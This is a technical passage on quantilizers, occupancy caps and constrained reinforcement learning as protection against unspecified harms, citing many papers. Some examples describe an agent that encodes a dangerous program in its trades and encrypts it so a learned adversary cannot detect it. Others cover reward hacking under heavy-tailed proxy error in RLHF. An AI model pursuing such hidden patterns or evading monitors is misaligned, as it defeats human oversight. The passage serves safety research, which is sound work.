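The same multiplication occurs in training language models, which write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training methods try to limit how much each update changes the model's probabilities. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two such methods, GRPO and GSPO. GRPO lets the ratio of new to old probability differ from 1 by roughly 0.1 for each token. GSPO instead limits the geometric average of these ratios over the whole response, letting it differ from 1 by roughly 0.0001. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.1 per token multiplies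 to about $10^{41}$, while an average ratio of 1.0001 multiplies to about 1.1.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that changing an early token matters more than changing a later one, because it affects everything the model writes afterwards. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves an entire response out of the training signal when it contains tokens that violate the trust region. It argues that leaving out only those tokens does not help, because the model's probabilities for them stay the same.

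*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* tightens the limit on the average ratio as $1/\sqrt{t}$ for a response of $t$ tokens. Capping the total ratio at a constant would require tightening it as $1/t$, so the total can still grow with length. These methods also compare successive versions of a model to keep training stable, rather than comparing the model with a trusted base policy. They provide evidence about compounding but do not limit unspecified costs.

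### Two games and a million trades

Taylor used a pair of games to show what happens when costs are not additive. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base policy picks both numbers uniformly and independently.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately at 12.5% picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1, for an average total of 1.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair picks from the best 12.5% of pairs, those with a total of at least 1.5, for an average total of about 1.67.

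If harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, the base policy causes it with probability $1/64$, quantilizing the pair causes it with probability $1/8$, and quantilizing the games separately always causes it. Relative to the base policy, the pair quantilizer multiplies the expected cost by 8, the most its cap allows for any cost, and the separate quantilizer multiplies it by 64. Part of the separate quantilizer's higher utility comes from this weaker protection. If it sampled from the top 35.4% in each game, so that the two factors multiplied to 8, its average total would be about 1.65, slightly below the pair quantilizer's.

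In Taylor's other, more extreme example, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base policy decides by tossing a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The AI trades so that the file contains the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade does any harm, and the AI never gives a trade more than twice its base probability. If costs were additive, it could cause at most twice the base policy's harm. But the base policy would write this file with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

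Whether an occupancy cap detects this depends on what the state records. If it records neither the time nor past trades, and the program has as many 0s as 1s, the agent's undiscounted frequencies of buying and selling match the base policy's. If the state records the minute, the largest ratio of the agent's frequencies to the base policy's is 2. The ratio reaches $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ only if the state records every past trade.

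Kosoy's averaging argument replaces any policy with a stationary one that has the same occupancies. If the state holds no memory of past actions, this trader's replacement chooses each action by coin toss, and the file it writes is almost certainly harmless. The replacement preserves additive costs but can completely change costs that depend on the history. Requiring a stationary policy would therefore block this scheme, but stationary policies can also produce harmful patterns.

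*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a ring of states on which an agent moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose the base policy moves clockwise 40% of the time and the agent 60%, and both start at a random place. Both visit every state equally often, because of the symmetry that *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses to simplify estimating a policy's reward. The agent's occupancy of any state-action pair is therefore at most 1.5 times the base policy's. Yet the probability that more than half of 100 moves are clockwise rises from 1.7% to 97%. If harm occurs only when most moves are clockwise, a cap of 1.5 on the occupancy ratio allows the probability of harm to increase almost 58-fold.

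### Recording the history in the state

A designer can turn any history cost into an additive one by including the whole history so far in the state. Each enlarged state then occurs at only one time, so discounting cancels from the occupancy ratio, and the occupancy-cap programme becomes one with history caps. Caps on complete histories are enough, because the probability of an unfinished history is the sum of the probabilities of the complete histories that extend it.

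The difficulty is the number of constraints, because each possible history needs its own cap. If an agent chooses between two trades each minute, there are $2^T$ histories after $T$ minutes. Twenty minutes require 1,048,576 caps, and the million trades in Taylor's example require a number of caps with more than 300,000 digits. Random events in the environment add more histories.

Tracking a known pattern takes far less memory. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) describes the standard construction, which combines the original state with the state of a finite automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) attaches the cost to the states of an automaton that recognizes a forbidden pattern, often only to the state that marks a violation. If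 the traders' employer knew the dangerous program, the automaton would need about a million states, one for each number of bits matched so far and one for any file that already differs.

An ordinary CMDP can then put a budget on the pattern. For the oil leaks, the state has to count how many months the engine has run while worn, up to ten. Someone still has to know that the tenth month is the dangerous one in order to set its budget to zero. The agent can then run each worn engine for nine months before it must replace it.

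What the agent must record about the past depends on the constraint. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent must stay within its budget at every moment, and it only has to record the total cost so far. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues constrain the highest cost along a path. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) does the same by recording the highest cost so far and counting only increases in it, which add up to the final maximum. A budget on this sum limits the expected maximum.

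A discounted budget also hardly limits a harmful pattern that takes 100 steps to complete. At $\gamma = 0.9$, harm at step 100 counts for less than 0.003% of the same harm at the start. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) handles a discounted cost together with an undiscounted limit on the probability that a trajectory goes wrong. It adds three variables to the state, one to record the relevant history, one to make the constraint additive, and one to track the discount.

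### Randomizing once

The agent can satisfy the history caps without listing them by drawing one complete policy from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution over policies and following it to the end. No policy becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so no history does either. This is the formal basis for Carey's treatment of a whole game as one action.

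The guarantee is harder to keep in practice because designers usually have records of episodes, not a distribution over complete policies. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best episodes step by step. Even a network that learned every choice perfectly could join the start of one episode to the end of another. In a game without chance events, it would still match the selected episodes' state-action frequencies and so protect against additive costs. But it could combine steps into a harmful sequence that no player ever produced.

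In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that also randomizes once, but without human demonstrations. The reward it observes in a state may be corrupt, meaning that it differs from the true reward. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 0.1% of states have corrupt rewards and enough states have high rewards, the agent's average true reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

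Agents usually cannot stay in one place and keep collecting rewards, so Everitt and colleagues extend the method to problems where every stationary policy settles into long-run state frequencies that do not depend on the starting state. The agent looks for policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, and picks each with a probability proportional to the size of its set. Sampling uniformly from all high-reward policies would not work, because if one corrupt state has a very high reward and there are many ways to reach it, most of the sampled policies may go there.

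The resulting guarantee is weak when agents must spend much of their time travelling between rewarding states, and the procedure is too inefficient to use. The guarantee also assumes that whether a state is corrupt never changes, which leaves open the case where the agent's actions can corrupt a state or make it sound again. The extension to several steps therefore doesn't cover harm that depends on how the agent reached a state.

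They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile. With four good tiles, an ordinary learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009 and the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, but the standard deviations were above 0.3. An agent that randomizes only once does not compound its risk over many steps, but if it draws the corrupt tile, it stays there.

### Between additive and unrestricted costs

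Taylor left open whether some assumption about costs would permit quantilizing each game separately while excluding the trader that writes a program. One candidate is that the cost is a sum of nonnegative terms that each depend on at most $k$ games. If the games are independent, quantilizing them separately then limits the expected cost to $(1/q)^k$ times the base policy's, because each game that a term depends on contributes a factor of at most $1/q$. The case $k=1$ gives the additive bound, and $k=2$ with $q = 12.5\%$ gives the factor of 64 in Taylor's example.

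This describes a useful range of costs, but it does not separate the two traders. Suppose one trade is more profitable than the other in every minute. A trader that quantilizes each minute at $q = 0.5$ always makes the more profitable trade, so it also writes one particular file with certainty. It differs from the program-writing trader only in how it chooses the file. Their probability ratios are identical, so no limit on ratios alone can permit one and forbid the other.

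An assumption about how harm relates to profit distinguishes the quantilizer from the program-writing trader. If the harmful files are fixed in advance, and buying and selling are equally likely to be profitable in each minute regardless of what happened before, then the quantilizer writes each file as often as the coin-tossing base policy does, averaged over possible price movements, while the program-writing trader does not. This protection depends on chance, so it fails against an opponent who can move prices and could make the profitable trades spell out the program.

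Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit which harms they cover by how hard the harms are to recognize. Their agent ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until these cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models, or lets a trusted mentor act. For any event that has never happened, such as the completion of the dangerous file, one model agrees with the true world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, so no observation before the event can count against it. If the agent still keeps this model, the agent itself will not cause the event.

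The event can depend on the whole history, and nobody has to specify it, as long as a program can recognize it within chosen limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the model that predicts disaster. If the agent halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, and this model's shortest description is at least a million bits long, then $w$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ or less, and the bound is below 1 only if $1-\beta$ is smaller still. The agent is also intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

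This guarantee concerns unprecedented events and does not limit how much more often the agent produces a pattern than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads earns twice the reward. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer would therefore eventually be 99% sure that the choices were biased, which would rarely happen with the mentor alone. This is consistent with the theorem, because the mentor's own choice may be the one that first convinces the observer.

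*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds the probability of every event defined on whole histories, but for an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted. These factors multiply over time, but $\theta$ shrinks as the agent learns, so the bound grows more slowly.

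The bound they prove is much weaker than a factor of $1/q$, because it falls only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With two actions, 100 steps, an initial weight of 1/2 on the true demonstrator and a plausibility threshold of 0.01, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability under about $10^{-4{,}600}$.

Their small simulation went much better than this bound would suggest. An imitator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent. Losing a client was a history cost, because a client would leave if the full record of recommendations no longer fitted their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

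## Protection against a chosen family of costs

Designers often know something about a harm they cannot name, such as what it depends on or where it cannot happen. This knowledge rules out some cost functions, and the rest form a family $F$. If a policy has to meet the quantilizer's bound only for costs in $F$, the agent can choose from more policies than the full density cap allows, and the bound still covers harms in $F$ that nobody has listed.

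### The rule for any family

For one cost $c$, the bound is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]/q$. Writing both sides as sums over occupancies and moving everything to one side gives the general rule. A policy limits every cost in $F$ to $1/q$ times the base policy's exactly when

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\frac{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}{q} - \mu_\pi(s,a)\Big)\,c(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in F.$$

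The term in brackets is the policy's slack, the amount by which it is below the density cap at that pair. The slack is negative where the policy exceeds the cap. The policy may exceed the cap at a pair if every cost in $F$ that is positive there is also large enough at pairs with positive slack to offset the excess.

In the four-action example, the base policy takes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.64, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, and $q$ is 0.1. An agent that always takes D has slacks of 6.4, 3, 0.5 and −0.9 on these actions. It breaks the bound for a cost of 1 on D alone but meets it for a cost of 2 on C and 1 on D, because $2 \times 0.5 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

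If $F$ contains a single cost $c$, the rule is a CMDP constraint with budget $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]/q$. A list of $m$ costs gives $m$ inequalities. These also cover every cost of the form $\sum_i w_i c_i$ with non-negative weights, because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results gives the inequality for that cost. If $F$ contains every non-negative cost, the rule becomes the density cap, because the inequality for each pair's indicator cost implies that the slack is non-negative at that pair.

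A cost needs no constraint if its highest possible value is at most $1/q$ times its average under the base policy, because no policy can then exceed that limit. With $q = 0.1$, this applies to any cost that is always 0 or 1 and that the base policy incurs at least a tenth of the time. Constraints therefore matter only for harms that are rare under the base policy.

### Harm as a weighted sum of features

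Suppose the designers can measure $k$ non-negative features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ of each state and action, and believe that the harm is a weighted sum of them:

$$c(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\phi_j(s,a), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Even when the weights are unknown, $k$ constraints are enough, one per feature: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_j] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\phi_j]/q$. This number does not depend on how many states and actions there are. In principle, none of the constraints is redundant, because all of the weight could be on any one feature.

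In the stock-market example, suppose the features are debt and pollution. Cornering a market takes 2 units of debt, buying shares on credit takes 1, and buying mining shares finances 1 unit of pollution. The human traders average 0.12 units of debt and 0.05 of pollution, and dividing by $q = 0.2$ gives budgets of 0.6 and 0.25. The most profitable policy within these budgets corners a market 30% of the time and otherwise buys bank shares. Its expected profit is 8.8, compared with 6.4 for the quantilizer. However harmful a unit of debt or pollution turns out to be, the agent causes at most five times as much harm through debt and pollution as the traders do.

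However, cornering a market does 100 in damage to other people, and this damage is not a weighted sum of debt and pollution. The traders cause an average of 2, the quantilizer 10, and this agent 30. Only the debt budget keeps the agent's average from being higher, and it was not set to limit this damage. If cornering a market required no debt, the agent would do it every time.

The loss is small if the features nearly capture the harm. Suppose some weighted sum of the features is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost at every state and action. Then

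$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]}{q} + \Big(1+\frac{1}{q}\Big)\varepsilon,$$

because the policy can meet up to $\varepsilon$ of unmodelled harm, and the budgets can be too generous by up to $\varepsilon/q$. This is useful for small errors spread over many states. It says almost nothing about a rare disaster that the features miss, since $\varepsilon$ is then about as large as the disaster.

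*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses a family of this kind for a learner that has no proxy utility and only watches an expert. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the designers must know whether each feature is good or bad. The learner looks for the policy with the largest improvement over the expert under the worst possible weights. If the costs are shortfalls in each feature, requiring this improvement to be at least zero is the family rule with $q = 1$.

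Their algorithm plays a repeated game. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. At the end, it picks one of these policies at random and follows it. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $k$. With enough demonstrations, the learner does at least as well as the expert, up to a small error, and often better. If the features do not quite capture the reward, the error in the paper's unnormalized totals increases by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which agrees with the formula above at $q = 1$.

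Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Their learner drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. An earlier algorithm, which matches the expert's average features, copied all of this behavior. Their learner instead drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

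This success depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. When designers are unsure, Syed and Schapire advise them to include both the feature and its negative. If designers do this for every feature, the learner is no longer guaranteed to improve on the expert and has to match the expert's feature averages, even when the expert is a terrible driver.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested what happens when training omits some features of the true reward. One of their methods trains an agent against the worst non-negative weights on the features of the proxy reward, and another trains it against a wider family of rewards defined by correlation with the proxy. The feature-based method did best when the worst case used only those features. The researchers then evaluated both methods with the features of the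 true reward, including some missing from training, such as a political component in a pandemic simulation. The feature-based method's performance declined, while the wider method lost little.

### States certified harmless

Designers may instead know that certain state-action pairs do no harm. Every cost in the family is then zero on those pairs, so the rule requires caps only on the others.

Certification is most valuable for actions that the base policy never takes, since their cap is otherwise zero. Suppose the four-action agent gets a new action, E, with a utility of 8. The quantilizer cannot take E, so its expected utility stays at 3.8. If the designers certify that E is harmless, the agent can take it 90% of the time and D the other 10%, for an expected utility of 8.2. The cap on D still holds, so any harm from D is at most ten times the base policy's. A mistaken certificate is also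 most dangerous for actions like E, because the base policy gives no evidence about them and nothing limits the harm they could do.

In a multi-step problem, a certificate for a state needs to cover only the harm in that state, even if the state can lead to dangerous ones, because the dangerous states are still capped. For example, a designer could certify running a low-mileage engine even though this wears the engine out, as long as worn engines keep their caps. This reasoning holds only for additive costs.

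Comparisons between harms also help. Suppose the designers know that D is never more harmful than C, but not how harmful either one is. Every cost consistent with this is a non-negative combination of indicators for A, for B, for C, and for C and D together. A shared cap of 0.6 on C and D therefore replaces the cap on D alone. The agent can take D 60% of the time and B otherwise, for an expected utility of 6.8. It takes D 60 times as often as the base policy does, but the base policy takes C often enough to keep the resulting harm within the bound. Without the comparison, the same shared cap would allow a 60-fold increase in a harm that only D causes.

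### An adversary that has to learn

A comment on Taylor's 2015 post about the cost-agnostic bound proposed a more general family, consisting of all cost functions that are efficient to compute and possible to learn. The commenter was almost certainly the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because a reply mentions the commenter's own post on mimicry, and Christiano wrote *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles.

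The comment raised two practical problems with quantilizers. In general, there seems to be no efficient way to sample from the best fraction $q$ of actions, and no way to train a model to do so, because the hidden cost is unavailable as a training signal. If $1/q$ is small, the agent can sample a number of actions from the base policy and choose among the best. This is too slow when $1/q$ is large and the agent has to search for good actions itself. In that case, a learned adversary could provide the training signal.

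One version is a betting game in which a second system sees an action and may bet that it came from the agent rather than from the base policy. With $q = 0.1$, it wins 1 unit per unit staked if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. If half of the actions come from each source, betting on action $a$ is profitable only when $\pi(a) > 10\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a)$, so a perfect bettor bets on exactly the actions that exceed the density cap. The stake on each action, between 0 and 1, is a cost function $c(a)$.

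Gradient descent can train the adversary and the agent together. The adversary adjusts the cost $c$ to increase $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]/q$, which requires only samples from the policy and the base distribution, not labels of harm. The agent learns to increase $U - \lambda c$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises as long as this difference is positive. If the adversary has found the cost in its family that maximizes the difference, and the difference is still not positive, the policy meets the bound for every cost in that family.

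Training against only the adversary's latest move can make the agent swing between C and D, much as adjusting the Lagrange multiplier did. Christiano's Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* recommends training the adversary on all of the agent's past strategies with equal weight, and rewarding it for being less predictable.

Christiano also warns that an adversary may tell the human and the agent apart by irrelevant habits. In his example, a human player sometimes collects a star that the agent cannot learn to collect. The adversary may then classify whoever gets the star as human, which leads the agent to chase stars instead of points. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars, so that the classification has to depend on another difference. The quantilizer's bound mostly avoids the problem, because missing the star is a cost of at most 1. With $q = 0.1$, the bound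 restricts the agent only if the human misses the star less than 10% of the time.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, built a similar game with $q = 1$. The adversary searches a class of cost functions for the one that best separates the agent's past policies from an expert's behaviour, and the agent then maximizes a known reward without exceeding the expert's level of that cost. Assuming that the true cost belongs to the class, they prove that training eventually produces a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero.

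They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with either a speed limit or a boundary it must not cross. The adversary could use only linear functions of the velocity or the position, and it recovered both limits. When the experts' actions were noisy, the adversary did not recover the limits exactly, but the robot was still as safe as the experts and earned more reward. These function classes were well matched to the true limits, so the tests give little evidence about harms that the adversary's functions cannot represent.

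An adversary can miss a harm because it lacks the relevant information. For example, an adversary that sees only the robot's velocity cannot penalize its position. The harm may also be impossible to learn. In Taylor's example, a trading agent writes a dangerous program through its pattern of buying and selling. If the agent encrypts the program first, and the computer that runs it has the key, the trades look random to anyone without the key. Even an adversary that sees the whole encrypted program then cannot win its bets. The cost can be computed efficiently with the key, but the adversary cannot learn it from samples. A full cap on histories would rule this policy out.

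Rare behaviour can also be missed, because the adversary's samples may not contain it. Sampling still works much better for costs within the family than for the full set of caps. By a standard statistical bound, about 96,000 independent decisions are enough to estimate the base policy's averages for a million candidate costs, each between 0 and 1, all to within 0.01 with 99% probability. The limits are these averages divided by $q$, so the error is divided by $q$ too, and at $q = 0.1$ the limits could be off by 0.1.

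### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also show which costs to constrain, but many sets of constraints fit the same behaviour, as *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) points out. If an expert never enters a room, the room may be dangerous, or the expert may have had no reason to go there.

Kim and colleagues use the known reward to distinguish these cases. If the expert could have earned more by entering the room, the room is probably forbidden. Demonstrations of one task may still leave so much unexplored that the adversary forbids everything the expert did not do. In a maze where the agent could pass through walls at a cost, a constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, the method approximately recovered the maze.

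Kim and colleagues show that recovering the true cost everywhere can require as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Safety on average over new tasks of the same kind takes far less data, because the number of example tasks needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate costs.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, identify safe policies without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. They assume that every demonstrator kept within the same unknown limits on costs, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of either sign. Their method computes each demonstrator's average features and allows any policy whose averages are a mixture of these. Any such policy is within the limits because every demonstrator is. Lindner, Chen and colleagues also prove that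 the set of allowed policies is as large as possible, since any policy outside it would break some possible limits that all the demonstrators respect.

For example, suppose one mechanic never replaces an engine, another replaces every worn engine, and both are within the unknown limits. A mixture of the two with weights of 0.275 and 0.725 has exactly the same occupancies as the mechanic who tosses a coin. The coin-tosser is therefore safe too, even if nobody has observed such a mechanic.

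A policy is in this set exactly when, for every cost that is a weighted sum of the features, its expected cost is no higher than the worst demonstrator's. The quantilizer's bound instead uses the demonstrators' average cost, multiplied by $1/q$. If one of 100 demonstrators is reckless, Lindner and colleagues' method would allow the agent to copy that person all the time, which could cause 100 times the group's average harm. A 0.1-quantilizer could cause at most ten times the average. However, if all the demonstrators are safe, Lindner and colleagues' method guarantees that the agent stays within the true limits, while the quantilizer's bound doesn't guarantee this.

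Lindner and colleagues tested the method on grids of 100 squares, with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of them. Across 100 random seeds, the method consistently produced safe policies, while methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations did not. In a driving simulation, they learned limits from demonstrations of left and right turns and then applied them to an agent driving straight on. The agent remained safe and, with about 200 demonstrations, also performed well. When the training algorithm failed to find a policy within the limits, a default controller stopped the car before the junction. The reward-based methods usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

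Kim and colleagues object that this approach makes the agent replay old behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. The driving result shows that this does not have to happen when there are few features, because many different policies then have the same average features. The objection is stronger when the features are the occupancies, because the agent can then only mix the demonstrated policies. *One-Class Decision Trees* also rejects the method for its test environments, because the safe set depends on average features.

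*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' game, with a classifier of visited states as the adversary, to train functions that keep a system inside a safe region. It again assumes a known reward. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains an agent to pursue a reward while reducing the difference between its occupancy measure and the expert's, without estimating costs. Only an exact match would give the cost-agnostic bound with $q = 1$, because one distribution can stay at or below another everywhere only if the two are equal. An approximate match can still leave a large ratio of the agent's occupancy to the expert's at a rare and harmful state.

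Demonstrations usually contain no examples of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also works from safe demonstrations. The latter's algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how safe each state is without recovering the underlying costs. It does this even for states that no expert visited, so that the agent can find its way back to safety. A density cap can't help the agent return, because the cap is zero in every state that the base policy never reaches. But no demonstration can confirm SafeQIL's estimates in states that no expert visited, so there is no bound on the harm an agent does there if it relies on them.

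## Protection against costs of limited variance

Designers may know only that a hidden cost does not vary much under the base policy. An agent that has to protect only against the family of costs with this property can exceed the density cap in places. The family includes costs that are negative in some states, so designers no longer have to rule out hidden benefits.

### A bound from the standard deviation

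Chi-squared divergence measures how far the agent's occupancy measure departs from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\Big)^2\Big] - 1.$$

It is zero if the agent copies the base policy, and infinite if the agent ever does something that the base policy never does.

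Let $m$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of a cost $c$ under the base policy. Both occupancy measures add up to 1, so subtracting $m$ from the cost leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c] = \sum_{s,a} \Big[\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}\,(c-m)\Big]\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}}\Big].$$

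By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' sum of squares times the square root of the second factors'. Here those square roots are $\sigma_c$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c] + \sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}.$$

The two sides are equal when the cost increases linearly with the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$. The worst cost is therefore spread over everything the agent does more often than the base policy, whereas under density caps it falls only on pairs at their cap.

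The proof does not depend on the sign of the cost, so the bound also holds when some costs are negative. In the trading example, the hidden benefit of holding cash and the hidden harm of cornering a market cancel out on average, but the cost still has a standard deviation of about 2,900. The 0.2-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 2.75, so the bound limits its expected loss to about 4,800, compared with an actual loss of 2,000.

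Like the occupancy cap, this bound covers only additive costs. The same proof works for whole histories, but the divergence then compounds. If an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a chi-squared divergence of 1, the divergence for the history is $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$.

### Compared with the density cap

Under a density cap, no ratio exceeds $1/q$, so $\chi^2 \le 1/q - 1$. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times the base policy's mean, and also at most the mean plus three standard deviations. The second bound is lower whenever the standard deviation is less than three times the mean. For a cost with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bounds are 10 and 2.5.

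For rare disasters, the density cap is much stronger than the limit on chi-squared divergence. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions. A policy within the cap at $q = 0.1$ causes one at most once in 100,000 decisions. A policy limited only to a chi-squared divergence of at most 9 can cause one about three times in a thousand decisions, 3,000 times as often as the base policy. The cost is 1 in a disaster and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation under the base policy is 0.001, a thousand times its mean.

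In the four-action example, the 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 5.53 and a KL divergence (the average log ratio) of 1.50. For comparison, the last two columns give the policy with the highest expected utility within each of these limits.

| Action | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | Best with chi-squared of 5.53 | Best with KL of 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
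| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Under the cap, the agent takes D 10 times as often as the base policy does, compared with about 20 times under the chi-squared limit and 46 times under the KL limit. The logarithm in the KL divergence grows slowly, so a KL limit lets the agent choose one rare action far more often than the base policy does if it stays close to the base policy elsewhere.

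### KL divergence and heavy tails

These three measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which differ in how much weight they put on large ratios. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the connection. KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1, the divergence of order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and the divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which Kosoy used.

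The lower the order, the more a designer has to assume about the cost. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit of order $\alpha$ controls a non-negative cost if the average of $c^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ under the base policy is finite. For infinite order that average is the mean, for order 2 it involves the square, and for order 1.1 it involves the eleventh power. At order 1 no fixed power is enough, and the bound uses an exponential. For every $\beta > 0$,

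$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) + \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{c/\beta}\big].$$

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the same expression for an adversary who worsens the distribution of a reward and incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. The bound is useless if the average of $e^{c/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$. That happens when the cost is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very high cost falls more slowly than exponentially.

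Suppose the base policy's cost exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.87. An agent raises the probability of costs above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 and otherwise copies the base policy. Its expected cost rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15. If it instead raises the probability of costs above a million to one in 100,000, the expected cost rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 in the first case to 100 million in the second.

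Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. For light-tailed distributions, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a heavy-tailed error in the learned reward would therefore let a model earn an enormous reward while staying very close to its base model in KL divergence and being no more useful. KL penalties on occupancy measures have the same problem.

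Quantilizers can have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples from the base distribution restricted to actions whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does apart from ties. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected true utility approaches the base policy's as the threshold rises. The cost-agnostic bound still holds, but in this limit the agent does no better than the base policy.

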